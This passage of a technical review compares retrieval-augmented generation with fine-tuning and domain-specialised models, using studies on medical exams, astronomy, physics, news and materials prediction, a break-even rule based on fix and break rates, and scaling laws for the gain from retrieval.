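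The fine-tuned models also had an easier way to answer, because they used a classification head, a small extra output layer that only chooses among the options. The other models had to give the highest probability to the right letter. Yang, Song and colleagues warn that supervised fine-tuning can mix learning facts with learning an answer format. QASC covers general science, much of which the models had probably met in pre-training, so a gain of more than 40 points there suggests that the original scores understated what the models knew.

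The retrieval result is also limited because each multi-hop question came from a single short text, so one good chunk usually held everything needed to answer it. Questions whose evidence is spread across several documents would be a harder test of retrieval.

### A medical test of all four combinations

*Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) tested a general model and a specialised one, each with and without retrieval, and kept everything else the same. The general model was Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has four billion weights, and the specialised one was MedGemma 4B, Google's medical version of it. Both were compressed to four bits per weight, as a small clinic might run them. They answered all 1,273 questions in the test set of MedQA, which has four-option questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

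The retriever searched the explanations that accompany answers in MedMCQA, a collection of Indian medical entrance questions. Buskila left out the questions and answer options to avoid leaking answers. For each MedQA question, the system compared the question and its four options with chunks of these explanations, discarded any that were too dissimilar, and placed the best three in the prompt. The prompt included a warning that the passages might be irrelevant. About 96% of questions received at least one chunk. Each setup answered every question three times, and the majority answer counted.

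| Model | Closed-book | With retrieval | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 46.4% | 47.3% | 156 of 682 | 145 of 591 |
| MedGemma 4B | 53.3% | 51.4% | 124 of 595 | 148 of 678 |

Specialisation raised closed-book accuracy by 6.8 points, a gain unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.0001). Retrieval raised Gemma's accuracy by 0.9 points and lowered MedGemma's by 1.9, but both changes could be due to chance (*p* = 0.56 and 0.16). MedGemma without retrieval scored 6.0 points higher than Gemma with it.

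Although the net changes were small, passages changed whether the answer was right on 301 questions for Gemma and 272 for MedGemma, more than a fifth of the test in both cases. Based on the counts in the table, Gemma's fix rate is 22.9% and its break rate is 24.5%. MedGemma's rates are 20.8% and 21.8%.

The passages may have been useful even though the fix and break rates were nearly equal. If they had only made a model switch to a different answer at random, equally often on every question, the fix rate would have been about a third of the break rate, because only one of the three alternatives to a wrong answer is right. Either the passages carried some useful information, or the models switched answers more readily on questions they had got wrong, but the counts don't show which.

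Buskila concludes that knowledge in the weights beat knowledge in the prompt at this scale. But MedGemma's advantage did not come from continued pre-training on medical text. According to Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), the developers added no medical text at that stage except what accompanied images. The model learned medicine from text later, by imitating a larger model's answers to exam questions, including 9,275 from MedQA's own training set, 182,806 from MedMCQA and about 200,000 synthetic ones.

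MedGemma's training data affects the result in two ways. The model was trained on questions from the same exam that Buskila used as the test, although Google held out the test questions. The retriever was also searching explanations for MedMCQA questions, many of which MedGemma had probably already seen in training, so the passages gave it less new information. Buskila suggests that MedGemma may already have learned much of what was in the collection, and Google's list of training data makes that more likely.

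The choice of model mattered more than either method. *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports that MedGemma 4B scored 64.4% on MedQA, 11 points above Buskila's figure. That gap is larger than the whole gain from specialisation, though compression, the prompt or the unofficial copy of the model that Buskila used could each explain part of it. In the same report, Qwen3 VL 4B, a general model of the same size, scored 76.8%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 95.1%.

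### The break-even rule

The fix and break rates determine how good a model can be before retrieval stops helping it. Retrieval pays when open-book accuracy is higher than closed-book accuracy *a*. With *f* for the fix rate and *b* for the break rate, as in the earlier formula, that means:

*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*f* > *a*

Subtracting *a*(1 − *b*) from both sides leaves the share of all questions that retrieval fixes on the left and the share that it breaks on the right:

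(1 − *a*)*f* > *ab*

Adding *af* to both sides gives *f* > *a*(*f* + *b*), and so

*a* < *f* / (*f* + *b*)

The right-hand side is the break-even accuracy. Retrieval raises the accuracy of models below it and lowers the accuracy of models above it. The size of the change is (*f* + *b*) times the model's distance from the break-even accuracy.

Gemma's break-even accuracy is 0.229 / (0.229 + 0.245), or about 48%. Its closed-book accuracy was slightly lower, at 46.4%, and it gained slightly. MedGemma had a closed-book accuracy of 53.3%, above its break-even point of about 49%, and it lost slightly. With this many questions, sampling error makes each break-even point uncertain by about five percentage points either way, so MedGemma's closed-book accuracy may not have been above its true break-even point.

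Retrieval does not always help a model with a low closed-book score. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) measured the same rates on general-knowledge questions that required a short written answer. Qwen2.5-7B answered 18.5% correctly without retrieval. With ordinary search, its fix rate was 8.0% and its break rate was 51.2%. These rates put the break-even accuracy at 13.5%, below the model's closed-book score, so retrieval lowered its accuracy by about three points. The search was poor, with a passage containing the answer among the top five for only 16.3% of questions.

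Pandey then gave the models passages that definitely contained the answer. The fix rate rose to 14.6%, the break rate fell to 41.6%, and the break-even accuracy rose to 26%. Retrieval now added 4.2 points, a modest gain given that the answer was always in the passages. The scoring exaggerates the damage somewhat, because answers had to match the reference almost word for word, so wordier correct answers counted as wrong. Pandey estimates that more lenient marking would raise the fix rate from 14.6% to about 21%.

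The two rates also change with the model and the search. *M4-RAG* (2025) tested models that answer questions about images and measured how many right answers stayed right and how many wrong ones the passages corrected. When the passages had poor relevance, the models kept only 40% to 60% of their right answers. Larger models tended to keep more of their right answers but often corrected fewer of their wrong ones. Rates from one system are therefore a poor guide to another, and anyone using the rule needs to measure both on their own questions, with their own model and documents.

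### Where retrieval won clearly

The astronomy results look very different. In *AstroRAG*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a retrieval system and tested it on AstroQA, a public set of astronomy questions in English and Chinese. The system first picks three chunks that are relevant to the question but not too similar to each other. It then reorders them with PageRank, the method Google's founders devised for ranking web pages, so a chunk ranks higher if it resembles both the question and the other chunks.

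| Model | Closed-book | With AstroRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat | 28.1% | 52.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.7% | 79.5% |
| AstroSage 8B (astronomy) | 41.7% | 77.5% |

AstroSage 8B, a smaller relative of the astronomy model in the previous section, gained 35.8 points when given documents. It scored 20 points higher than the general-purpose Mistral without documents and two points lower with them. On this test, access to the right documents improved scores more than specialisation did.

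The experiment shows a larger gain than an ordinary user would see, for two reasons. First, the system built a temporary index for each question containing only that question's background documents, so the retriever only had to find the right paragraph within them. Second, Mistral's closed-book score is suspiciously low. It is below the 25% expected from guessing on four options, and its F1 score, which falls when a model neglects some of the options, was only 9.2%. A model that chose the same letter for almost every question would get about these two scores. Mistral's 58-point gain therefore probably includes learning from the prompt how to answer at all.

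Wang and colleagues also tested free-text answers on their own test set, scoring each answer by how much of the reference wording it shared. Retrieval added only about 2.5 to 5.5 points. This measure is rough because a correct answer in different words scores badly.

Small models also did better on physics problems with retrieval than with fine-tuning. *Reason, Reward, Refine* (Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested four models of 1 to 3.8 billion weights. For retrieval, the models could search a store of physics formulas and constants, without any worked examples. For comparison, they were fine-tuned with supervision on 2,494 problems with step-by-step solutions, mostly from preparation books for India's engineering entrance exam. The researchers also developed a more elaborate training method, in which GPT-4o finds the first wrong step in a model's solution and explains the error, the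 model tries again, and the training rewards it according to how far it gets before going wrong. The scores are averages over five physics tests.

| Model | Closed-book | Supervised fine-tuning | Formula store | Step-by-step reward training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.1% | 41.0% | 53.3% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32.5% | 37.5% | 41.1% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.8% | 44.0% | 51.2% | 64.4% |
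| Phi 3.5 Mini 3.8B | 50.5% | 51.0% | 54.3% | 61.5% |

The formula store beat supervised fine-tuning in 19 of the 20 pairings of model and test. These are standard textbook formulas, so the pre-training data almost certainly included them. Retrieval can evidently help with familiar principles as well as unfamiliar facts, perhaps because a small model has trouble recalling the right formula when needed.

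Retrieval's gains were slightly smaller on harder problems, averaging 5.8 points on the two harder tests, JEEBench and PhysicsQA, compared with 7.0 on the three easier ones. A formula is only the start of a long derivation, and Jaiswal and colleagues note that a model can retrieve the correct principle and still misapply it.

The test did not show fine-tuning at its best, because the training set was small and each method had only one training run. Supervised fine-tuning made two of the four models perform worse than they did with no training. Reward training beat the formula store in 18 of the 20 pairings. It isn't a pure alternative to retrieval, though, since the feedback included formulas from the same store when a model misapplied a concept during training.

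### Why the verdicts differ

Some of the largest differences come from what the collection contains. Retrieval added 39 points for Mistral on the 2023 events, 38 on the 2024 events and 36 for AstroSage on astronomy. In each case the collection held the text the question was written from, or documents that came with it. In the medical test, the collection held explanations for a different exam, and retrieval added almost nothing. Buskila points out that earlier medical studies found larger gains when the documents closely matched the source of the questions. An engineering firm will usually be somewhere between these cases. Its files may contain the strength of the plain-weave laminate, but nobody has checked that they answer every question.

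New facts also favour retrieval. Without worked examples, Mistral gained between 3.0 and 12.5 points from the retrieved passages on the MMLU subjects, compared with 39 points on events it could not have read about. When closed-book accuracy is low because the facts were missing from the model's training data, retrieval can correct many wrong answers and has few right ones to spoil. At the other extreme, most questions on the medical exam require combining a patient's symptoms and test results into a diagnosis, and Buskila suggests that even a relevant passage may not shorten that reasoning.

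The training method matters just as much, and methods have improved since 2023. In *SPA*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use seven fixed prompts to have a language model rewrite each document many times, for example as a case study, a discussion or a teacher's explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on rewritten versions of 200 Wikipedia passages and asked it questions without the passages. It got 58.2% right with five versions of each passage and 70.7% with 27. They tried as many as 3,200 versions per passage. They present the method as a complement to retrieval, not a replacement. Yang reports that EntiGraph, another training method, came within about four points of retrieval on its set of articles.

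A direct test of a stronger method against stronger retrieval comes from Xu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *RING*. Their collection was about 170,000 Chinese news documents from June and July 2025, with an English translation, and their models were older than the news. RING leaves the original weights in place and adds a second copy of one component in each layer to store the new text. Training then proceeds in three stages:

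1. Continued pre-training stores the news in the added weights.
2. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to write out the relevant passage from memory before it answers.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for reproducing the right passage and for answering correctly.

| Method, English questions | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 6.8% | 7.3% |
| Ordinary training of all weights | 26.9% | 28.8% |
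| Retrieval, best single passage | 33.8% | 31.8% |
| Retrieval, ten passages reranked to three | 39.5% | 38.3% |
| RING | 35.1% | 41.2% |

Retrieval beats ordinary training at both model sizes. RING beats simple retrieval at both sizes and the best retrieval pipeline on the larger model. On the Chinese questions, however, the best pipeline beats RING by 8.7 points on the smaller model and 1.9 on the larger. Without reinforcement learning, RING's score on the smaller model drops from 35.1% to 28.4%, barely above ordinary training. The weights already contained most of the news, but the model needed training to recall it.

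This comparison has its own bias, because RING was trained on questions about other documents in the collection, while the retrieval pipelines differed only in how they searched. RING starts its answers about ten times faster than the best pipeline on the smaller model and six times faster on the larger one. But it needs further training whenever the collection changes, and Xu and colleagues warn that it can distort a passage it writes from memory.

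None of the head-to-head tests above used a model with more than 14 billion weights. Buskila thinks a four-billion-weight model may be too small to read three new passages and solve a hard question at the same time. Small models also have the most to gain from an outside store of facts. According to *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, an earlier system, RETRO, used one to match larger models. The break-even rule is much harder to meet with a strong model. Gemini 3 Pro scores 95.1% on MedQA, so retrieval would help it only if the fix rate were more than 19 times the break rate.

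Reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer, change the comparison again. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) describes a pilot study in which ordinary document retrieval gave such models little gain on mathematics, science and coding questions, and sometimes lowered their accuracy. The retrieved web pages covered the topic broadly but rarely matched the step the model was working on. Most of the models in the head-to-head tests were older or smaller and answered without such reasoning, so the gains in those tests, large or small, may not carry over to today's best models.

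Multiple-choice exams favour whichever method includes practice on them. Supervised fine-tuning on exam questions teaches the format along with the subject, which probably helped both MedGemma and the classifiers in the 2024 events test. Retrieval can also benefit from the format, because a system can search with the answer options as well as the question, as Buskila's and AstroRAG's did. Neither advantage applies when an engineer asks an open question about a laminate, with no answer options.

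Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, complicates the older public tests. It raises closed-book scores, which leaves less room for improvement and makes retrieval look less useful. Questions about events after the training cutoff avoid this problem, but a language model usually writes them from the passages themselves. Such questions probably share more wording with their source than a real user's would, which makes the search easier. Closed-book scores on recent events also depend on more than whether the model has seen the facts. Mistral got 48.1% on the 2023 events, almost twice the guessing rate, and Ovadia and colleagues attribute part of this to reasoning and older knowledge.

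| Study | Questions and models | Conditions that affected the result | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovadia and colleagues | Five academic subjects; 7B models | Plain training on one wording of each fact; best number of chunks chosen afterwards | Retrieval, in 28 of 30 comparisons |
| Ovadia and colleagues | Events of 2023; 7B models | Every question written from a chunk in the collection | Retrieval, by 19 to 31 points over training with paraphrases |
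| Yang, Song and colleagues | Multi-hop questions on events of 2024; 7B models | Fine-tuning and test questions written from the same passages | Supervised fine-tuning, then retrieval, then plain training |
| Buskila | Medical licensing questions; 4B models | Specialised model had practised on the same exam; collection came from a different one | Specialised model without retrieval, but its lead over the same model with retrieval may be chance |
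| Wang and colleagues | Astronomy questions; 7B to 13B models | Retriever searched only the documents belonging to each question | Retrieval; the specialised model lost its lead |
| Jaiswal and colleagues | Physics problems; 1B to 3.8B models | Small fine-tuning set; collection contained only formulas and constants | Retrieval over supervised fine-tuning; reward training over both |
| Xu and colleagues | News from 2025; 8B and 14B models | Elaborate training method against a tuned search pipeline | Retrieval on 8B and on 14B in Chinese; trained-in knowledge on 14B in English |

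## Does retrieval still help a model that has already learned the domain?

A model trained on a field's text usually still gains from retrieval, mostly on questions that depend on a specific fact. The medical test in the previous section cannot settle this, because MedGemma, which scored slightly lower when Buskila added passages, differed from Gemma in exam practice as well as medical knowledge. A cleaner experiment is to train one model design on different amounts of text, then give every version the same documents to search.

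### A scaling law for training and retrieval

For *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, researchers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and elsewhere trained from scratch models of six sizes, ranging from 30 million to 3 billion weights, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. The searchable collection held up to 20 billion tokens from the same source. In the main condition, the training text and the searchable text did not overlap, so no document was both trained on and available for retrieval. For each question, an embedding model picked the five best-matching chunks of 900 tokens.

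The team scored the models by perplexity, which measures how strongly a model expects the right answer. It is the exponential of the average loss per character of that answer, so a model that was certain of the answer would score 1, and higher scores are worse. This formula fitted the results:

L(N, D, R) = P(N, D) − C × (N/10⁹)^(−δ) × (D/10N)^(−ζ) × log(1 + ηR/10⁹)

- L is the perplexity of a model with N weights, D training tokens and R datastore tokens.
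- P(N, D) is the perplexity without retrieval. It falls towards a floor as the model or its training grows. Everything after the minus sign is the gain from retrieval.
- C sets the size of that gain.
- δ describes how the gain changes with model size. If δ is positive, smaller models gain more.
- ζ describes how the gain changes with training tokens per weight. If ζ is positive, more training leaves less for retrieval to add.
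- η describes how early the gain sets in as the datastore grows. In every fit it ended at its upper limit of 10⁶, so the data show only that the gain rises with the logarithm of R.

For SimpleQA, a test of short questions about obscure facts, the fitted values are C = 0.01007, δ = 0.814 and ζ = 0.388. Take two models, each with ten training tokens and one datastore token per weight. The ζ term is then 1 for both. With natural logarithms, the predicted gains are:

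- One billion weights: 0.01007 × log(1 + 10⁶) = 0.01007 × 13.8 ≈ 0.139
- Three billion weights: 0.01007 × 3^(−0.814) × log(1 + 3 × 10⁶) = 0.01007 × 0.409 × 14.9 ≈ 0.061

The larger model gains only 44% as much from retrieval as the smaller one, although its datastore is three times the size. Increasing training tokens per weight tenfold also reduces the gain, multiplying it by 10^(−0.388), or about 0.41.

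Both exponents were positive on all but two of the nine tests, CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA, which test everyday reasoning. The law predicted results for unseen combinations of size and training with an average error of 6.3%, compared with 7.0% for a version that gave every model the same gain and 9.2% for one with no retrieval term. Model size and training therefore affect the gain from retrieval, but allowing for them improves the predictions only modestly.

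With one datastore token per weight, the models had already achieved a median of 91% of their largest gain, and datastores up to 20 times as large added little. A random billion tokens of web text will seldom contain the answer to an obscure question, so much of this early gain probably came from text that was only on the right topic. When the researchers read the retrieved passages, they often found the correct topic without the needed name or date. These results therefore don't show that a small collection is good enough for an engineering firm, because it may lack the one report that a question needs.

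The team also calculated how many training tokens one datastore token could replace. A datastore token replaced less than one training token when the model had been trained on fewer than about five tokens per weight, and more than one above that, because further training had begun to help less. This comparison leaves out computation. Embedding a 20-billion-token datastore took about a quarter of the computation used to train the largest model, and each retrieved passage adds to the computation needed to answer.

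### Retrieving text the model has already read

If training stored text perfectly, looking up the same text again would add nothing. The researchers tested this by building a second set of datastores from documents the models had trained on. They split the gain from retrieving unseen text into an access benefit, which remains when the datastore holds only familiar text, and a novelty premium, which is the rest. For models of 728 million to 3 billion parameters, the access benefit was 72% to 92% of the total gain. The novelty premium was largest in lightly trained models and approached zero as training increased.

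A likely reason is that models store more than they can recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested storage by giving a model the preceding text of the article and asking it to supply the fact. Their criterion for recall was strict, requiring a model to answer four separate questions correctly, two of them in the reverse direction. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% of them when they answered without writing out reasoning first.

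The best models had stored rare facts almost as often as popular ones, but the gap in recall between the two often exceeded 25 points. Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly. A retrieved passage can also supply these facts. The storage rates were measured on facts from Wikipedia, which training collections usually include in full, so they are probably much lower for facts from a single test report.

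### Why the best measure of gain matters

Larger and more heavily trained models gained more accuracy from retrieval on all six multiple-choice tests, the opposite of the perplexity result on five of them. When the researchers refitted the law to the error rate, both exponents were negative on every test. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the fits imply that ten times as much training per weight cuts the perplexity gain by about 31% but makes the accuracy gain more than six times as large.

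Retrieval can raise the likelihood of the right answer without improving multiple-choice accuracy, because the model's choice depends on how the right option compares with the others. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 5% and a wrong one 40%. A passage that raises the right option to 10% doubles its likelihood, but the model still answers wrongly. A larger model might start at 35% against 40%, and a passage that raises the right option to 42% changes its answer. A passage on the right topic can also make the wrong options more likely along with the right one, which improves the likelihood score without helping the model choose correctly.

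The pattern is similar for free-text answers. In Pandey's test with passages that contained the answer, smaller models did worse than the 7-billion-parameter model in the previous section. The fix rate was 12.8% at 3 billion parameters, 10.0% at 1.5 billion and zero at 360 million. The break rate was 45.6% at 3 billion and 57.0% at 1.5 billion. At every size, the most common failure was an answer that had no meaningful overlap with the passage.

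Retrieval probably does not keep helping as models become very large. On the image questions in *M4-RAG*, it helped smaller models, but the largest models did as well or better without it. Reasoning models continued to benefit from retrieval up to larger sizes.

The scaling law has other limits. Its largest model had 3 billion weights, and no model in the main runs had more than about 150 training tokens per weight, compared with nearly 2,000 for Llama 3.1 8B. The team used one embedding model, one chunk size and no reranker, and five chunks of 900 tokens could fill the models' context window. Better search would probably have produced larger gains. All the text came from the general web, so the law is not direct evidence about continued pre-training on a specialised collection. The 72% to 92% figure refers to perplexity and, given the reversal, may not hold for accuracy.

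### Retrieval as a compute multiplier

In an earlier study, *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time Is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of retrieval on accuracy with much larger models. They trained five models on web pages, scientific papers, Wikipedia and mathematics, then let them search the same collections, about 1.2 trillion tokens in all. They fitted a curve relating the models' closed-book accuracy on MMLU, the broad academic test, to the computation used in training. For each model with retrieval, they read off the curve how much computation a model without retrieval would need to match its accuracy. The compute multiplier is that figure divided by the computation actually used.

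| Model size | Closed-book | With retrieval | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4 billion weights | 48.7% | 60.6% | 5.3 |
| 12.6 billion | 60.2% | 69.4% | 7.2 |
| 23.3 billion | 66.2% | 74.1% | 4.7 |
| 36.8 billion | 71.1% | 77.8% | 4.2 |
| 77.8 billion | 76.3% | 81.9% | 2.9 |

The multiplier averaged 4.9. It is least certain for the largest model, where it had to be extrapolated because matching that model's score would take more computation than any training run in the study used.

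Retrieval added 11.9 points to the smallest model's score and 5.5 to the largest's, but it removed about 23% of errors at every model size. The largest models gained fewer points because they had fewer errors to correct, and there is no evidence in these scores that they used the passages less well.

Most of the gain did not depend on new text. When the smallest model could search only the exact documents it had trained on, it scored 58.6%, keeping 83% of the gain from searching the whole collection. That share is within the range the perplexity study found. Fang and colleagues found 14.1% of the MMLU questions in the collections, but removing every document that shared a run of 16 tokens with a question hardly changed the gain, so copied test questions do not explain it.

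The multiplier varied a good deal by subject:

| MMLU subjects | Average multiplier | Multiplier at 77.8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Science, technology and mathematics | 6.2 | 3.5 |
| Humanities | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Social sciences | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Other, mainly health and business | 9.3 | 6.5 |

Fang and colleagues expected retrieval to help most where recall matters most, so the high figure for science surprised them. They suggest that scientific knowledge may be harder to absorb in training. In the 6.4-billion-weight model, the source of the gain also differs between subjects. Retrieval added 21.1 points in medical genetics with the full datastore and 19.5 with one only as large as the model's training text. In high school physics, the gains were 16.9 and 5.7 points, so much of the physics gain came from having more text to search. The figures for single subjects are rough because the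 question sets are small.

### Which questions gain

Retrieval helps most with rare facts. When Fang and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct access to their collections, its score on SimpleQA rose from 1.5% to 74.0%. The score also depended on how the text had been prepared. Using copies of Wikipedia from the same month, the model scored 59.1% with a widely used version and 69.0% with one that the researchers extracted themselves, which kept more of the tables and information boxes. Technical reports put many of their most important numbers in tables, so losing tables during extraction could easily affect an engineering collection too.

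Reasoning cannot always replace retrieval for rare facts. *Think Before You Link* (2026) describes tests in which small models matched names in a text to entries in a knowledge base. For rare entries, reasoning made a significant difference only when combined with search. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovers many rare facts, but the models they tested had already stored those facts, and a small model may not have.

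Retrieval also helps a lot with new research findings, and a medical benchmark shows how this works in a domain-trained model. In *MRAG*, Li and Zhu (2026) gave models eight passages from Wikipedia and PubMed, a database of medical papers. The models included MEDITRON, a medical model built by continued pre-training, and Qwen2.5-72B, a general model of about the same size.

| Test | MEDITRON 70B, closed-book | MEDITRON 70B, with retrieval | Qwen2.5-72B, closed-book | Qwen2.5-72B, with retrieval |
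|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA (findings of papers) | 43.4% | 53.4% | 30.9% | 69.2% |
| BioASQ (biomedical research) | 68.4% | 76.8% | 64.3% | 81.7% |
| MedQA (licensing exam) | 51.6% | 49.5% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| MedMCQA (entrance exam) | 46.7% | 45.9% | 43.9% | 43.0% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 64.9% | 65.4% | 70.6% | 68.5% |
| Average | 55.0% | 58.2% | 53.1% | 63.9% |

Nearly all the gain came from the two research tests. On the exams, which test established medical knowledge, retrieval changed little and sometimes lowered scores. For example, GPT-4o's score on the medical subjects of MMLU fell from 93.1% to 92.5% with retrieval, while its PubMedQA score rose from 57.2% to 78.3%. The PubMedQA gains are probably inflated, because the search could find the papers the questions were based on. Qwen's PubMedQA score without retrieval was also below the one third expected from guessing at random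 among yes, no and maybe.

Retrieval raised MEDITRON's scores by 3.2 points on average and Qwen's by 10.8. Li and Zhu suggest that Qwen follows instructions better and makes better use of documents. If MEDITRON had gained less because it already knew the content of the passages, it should have kept its lead when both models were given them, but on PubMedQA it fell 16 points behind. Domain training can therefore reduce the gain from retrieval without making the documents redundant, if the resulting model is worse at using them.

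A small pharmacy test suggests the same. *DrugRAG* (Kazemzadeh, Mokhtari Dizaji and colleagues, 2025) tested a biomedical version of Llama 3 8B and the general Llama 3.1 8B on 141 exam-style questions. Without retrieval, both answered 46% correctly. With short summaries of drug information in the context, each got ten questions wrong that it had previously got right, but the general model corrected 42 wrong answers and the biomedical model only 30. Gemini 3 Pro rose from 75% to 84%, though that gain could be due to chance (*p* = 0.067). OpenAI's reasoning model o3 chose the search terms for every question, so the smaller models also benefited from its analysis of the case.

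Retrieval helps least with arithmetic problems. In the scaling experiment, it made almost no difference on GSM8K, a set of school word problems that already contain all the needed facts. The search returned worksheets, forum posts and product listings. On factual questions, one date in a retrieved passage could be enough to correct an answer. With such a passage, one model changed its date for the election of Australia's first prime minister from 1977 to 1901.

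Problems that require a scientific principle fall between the two. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, retrieval with a reranker raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 28.3% to 36.0% in physics, from 26.4% to 28.6% in chemistry and from 46.2% to 46.7% in biology. The physics gain fits Jaiswal and colleagues' earlier finding that small models benefit from a store of formulas. The same model gained 8.1 points on a mathematics test, but Fang and colleagues found 32% of that test's questions in their collections, so some of the gain may come from copying.

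Retrieval can also improve answers on average while making many individual answers worse. *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2026) reports that retrieval improved answers on average in three sets of questions. On one of them, HotpotQA, which requires joining facts from several documents, retrieval made the answer worse for more than 30% of questions.

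### Predicting material properties from past records

Retrieval can also help when the datastore does not contain the answer. *Verified experience improves materials prediction with large language models* (Zhang and Tsuda, 2026) tested one general model, Qwen3.8-27B, on 22 prediction tasks with at most 48 cases each. The plain retrieval system, called static RAG, searched a library of past examples with known outcomes instead of papers, and chose those with a similar composition, crystal structure or manufacturing process.

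Retrieval improved the model's results on 21 of 22 tasks. In one, the model predicted a crystal's bulk modulus, its resistance to being squeezed from all sides. When it was given similar crystals with their known values, its average error fell from 42.0 to 18.0 gigapascals. The exception was predicting whether an attempt to grow crystals of a vanadium compound would succeed. The model's macro-F1 on that task, a score that gives every outcome equal weight however rare it is, fell slightly from 0.514 to 0.498.

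The drop on crystallisation is too small to mean much. With 48 cases, one changed answer could cause it, and Zhang and Tsuda ran no significance tests. They did try the model on a second set of cases, from groups of materials that were absent from the first set, with at most 32 per task. The results for five tasks show which gains held up:

| Task | First set, without records | First set, with records | Second set, without records | Second set, with records |
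|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk modulus, average error (gigapascals) | 42.0 | 18.0 | 32.1 | 15.3 |
| Formation energy, average error (electronvolts per atom) | 0.527 | 0.231 | 0.588 | 0.163 |
| Furnace temperature for calcination, average error (°C) | 228.6 | 195.4 | 145.0 | 190.6 |
| Product of a solid-state reaction, exact formula correct | 27.1% | 43.8% | 40.6% | 31.3% |
| Crystallisation, macro-F1 | 0.514 | 0.498 | 0.429 | 0.458 |

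Retrieval improved predictions of the two crystal properties by more than half in both sets. Predictions of crystallisation improved slightly in the second set, while those of the reaction product and furnace temperature got worse. A crystal's stiffness depends closely on its composition and structure, so the values for similar crystals narrow the estimate. The result of a chemical procedure can change with small differences in conditions, so records of similar procedures are probably a less reliable guide.

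The study used a general model throughout, so it doesn't show how much a domain-trained one would have gained. It also didn't test a model that could read papers. The second set shared no material groups with the first, but the paper doesn't describe a similar separation between the test cases and the library. Some gains may therefore depend on the library containing materials very closely related to those tested, as it might at a company that develops variants of one product.

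For predictions of this kind, a firm with enough records could use a graph neural network, which works directly on the arrangement of atoms, instead of retrieval or continued pre-training. Zhang and Tsuda tested one on the same crystals. Its bulk-modulus error in the first set was 15.8 gigapascals, only slightly lower than that of the language model with records. Its formation-energy error was 0.026 electronvolts per atom, about a ninth of the language model's.

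## Why does a search for technical material return irrelevant passages?

Most retrievers rank passages by how closely their meaning matches the question. In technical fields, a closely matching passage often lacks the fact or principle that the answer depends on, and the passage that would help may describe something quite different. Medical experts who checked the output of a typical system found that only about a fifth of the retrieved passages contained anything needed for the answer.

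### Similarity and usefulness

A skater spinning at two turns per second pulls in her arms, which cuts her moment of inertia (how strongly a body resists changes in its spin) from 4.0 to 1.6 kg m². How fast does she spin now? No outside force twists her, so her angular momentum (moment of inertia times spin rate) stays constant. She now spins at 2 × 4.0 ÷ 1.6 = 5 turns per second.

Suppose the collection contains two solved problems, and only the second helps. In the first, a skater pushes off the wall of the rink, and the solution uses conservation of linear momentum. In the second, a star shrinks and spins faster, and the solution uses conservation of angular momentum.

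Vector search ranks texts by the dot product of their vectors with the question's vector. In practice, these vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers with no simple meaning. This toy version uses three, which stand for ice skating, astronomy and angular momentum.

| Text | Ice skating | Astronomy | Angular momentum | Dot product with the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 | |
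| Skater at the wall | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.85 |
| Shrinking star | 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.16 |

The search ranks the skater at the wall first by a wide margin. The star would come first only if the angular momentum column had almost seven times its current weight. Real embedding models are less crude but face the same difficulty, because a problem names its objects and usually leaves the solver to identify the principle.

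### Physics Olympiad problems

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of search in *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Olympic-Level Physics Problem Solving*. Their benchmark, PhoPile, has 390 test problems from Olympiads held between 2019 and 2021 and a searchable collection of 2,662 older problems with reference answers, since students also prepare with past papers. In the main test, the system retrieved the two older problems most similar to each question and added them to the prompt. GPT-4 marked every solution out of ten, and the pass rate is the share that earned full marks.

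| Model | Pass rate without retrieval | Worst of four retrievers | Best of four retrievers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 26.4% | 24.1% | 25.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 17.2% | 15.9% | 30.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 5.4% | 19.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.0% | 7.7% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-Math | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.1% |

Retrieval lowered the pass rate in 14 of the 20 pairings of model and retriever. The largest gain, Gemini Pro's rise to 30.5%, is doubtful because its average mark fell slightly while its pass rate nearly doubled. The paper's table also contains an obvious misprint elsewhere. Small differences mean little because the marking was rough, with GPT-4 giving the same mark as human instructors only 37% of the time and coming within two marks 73% of the time. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones solve far more of these problems unaided.

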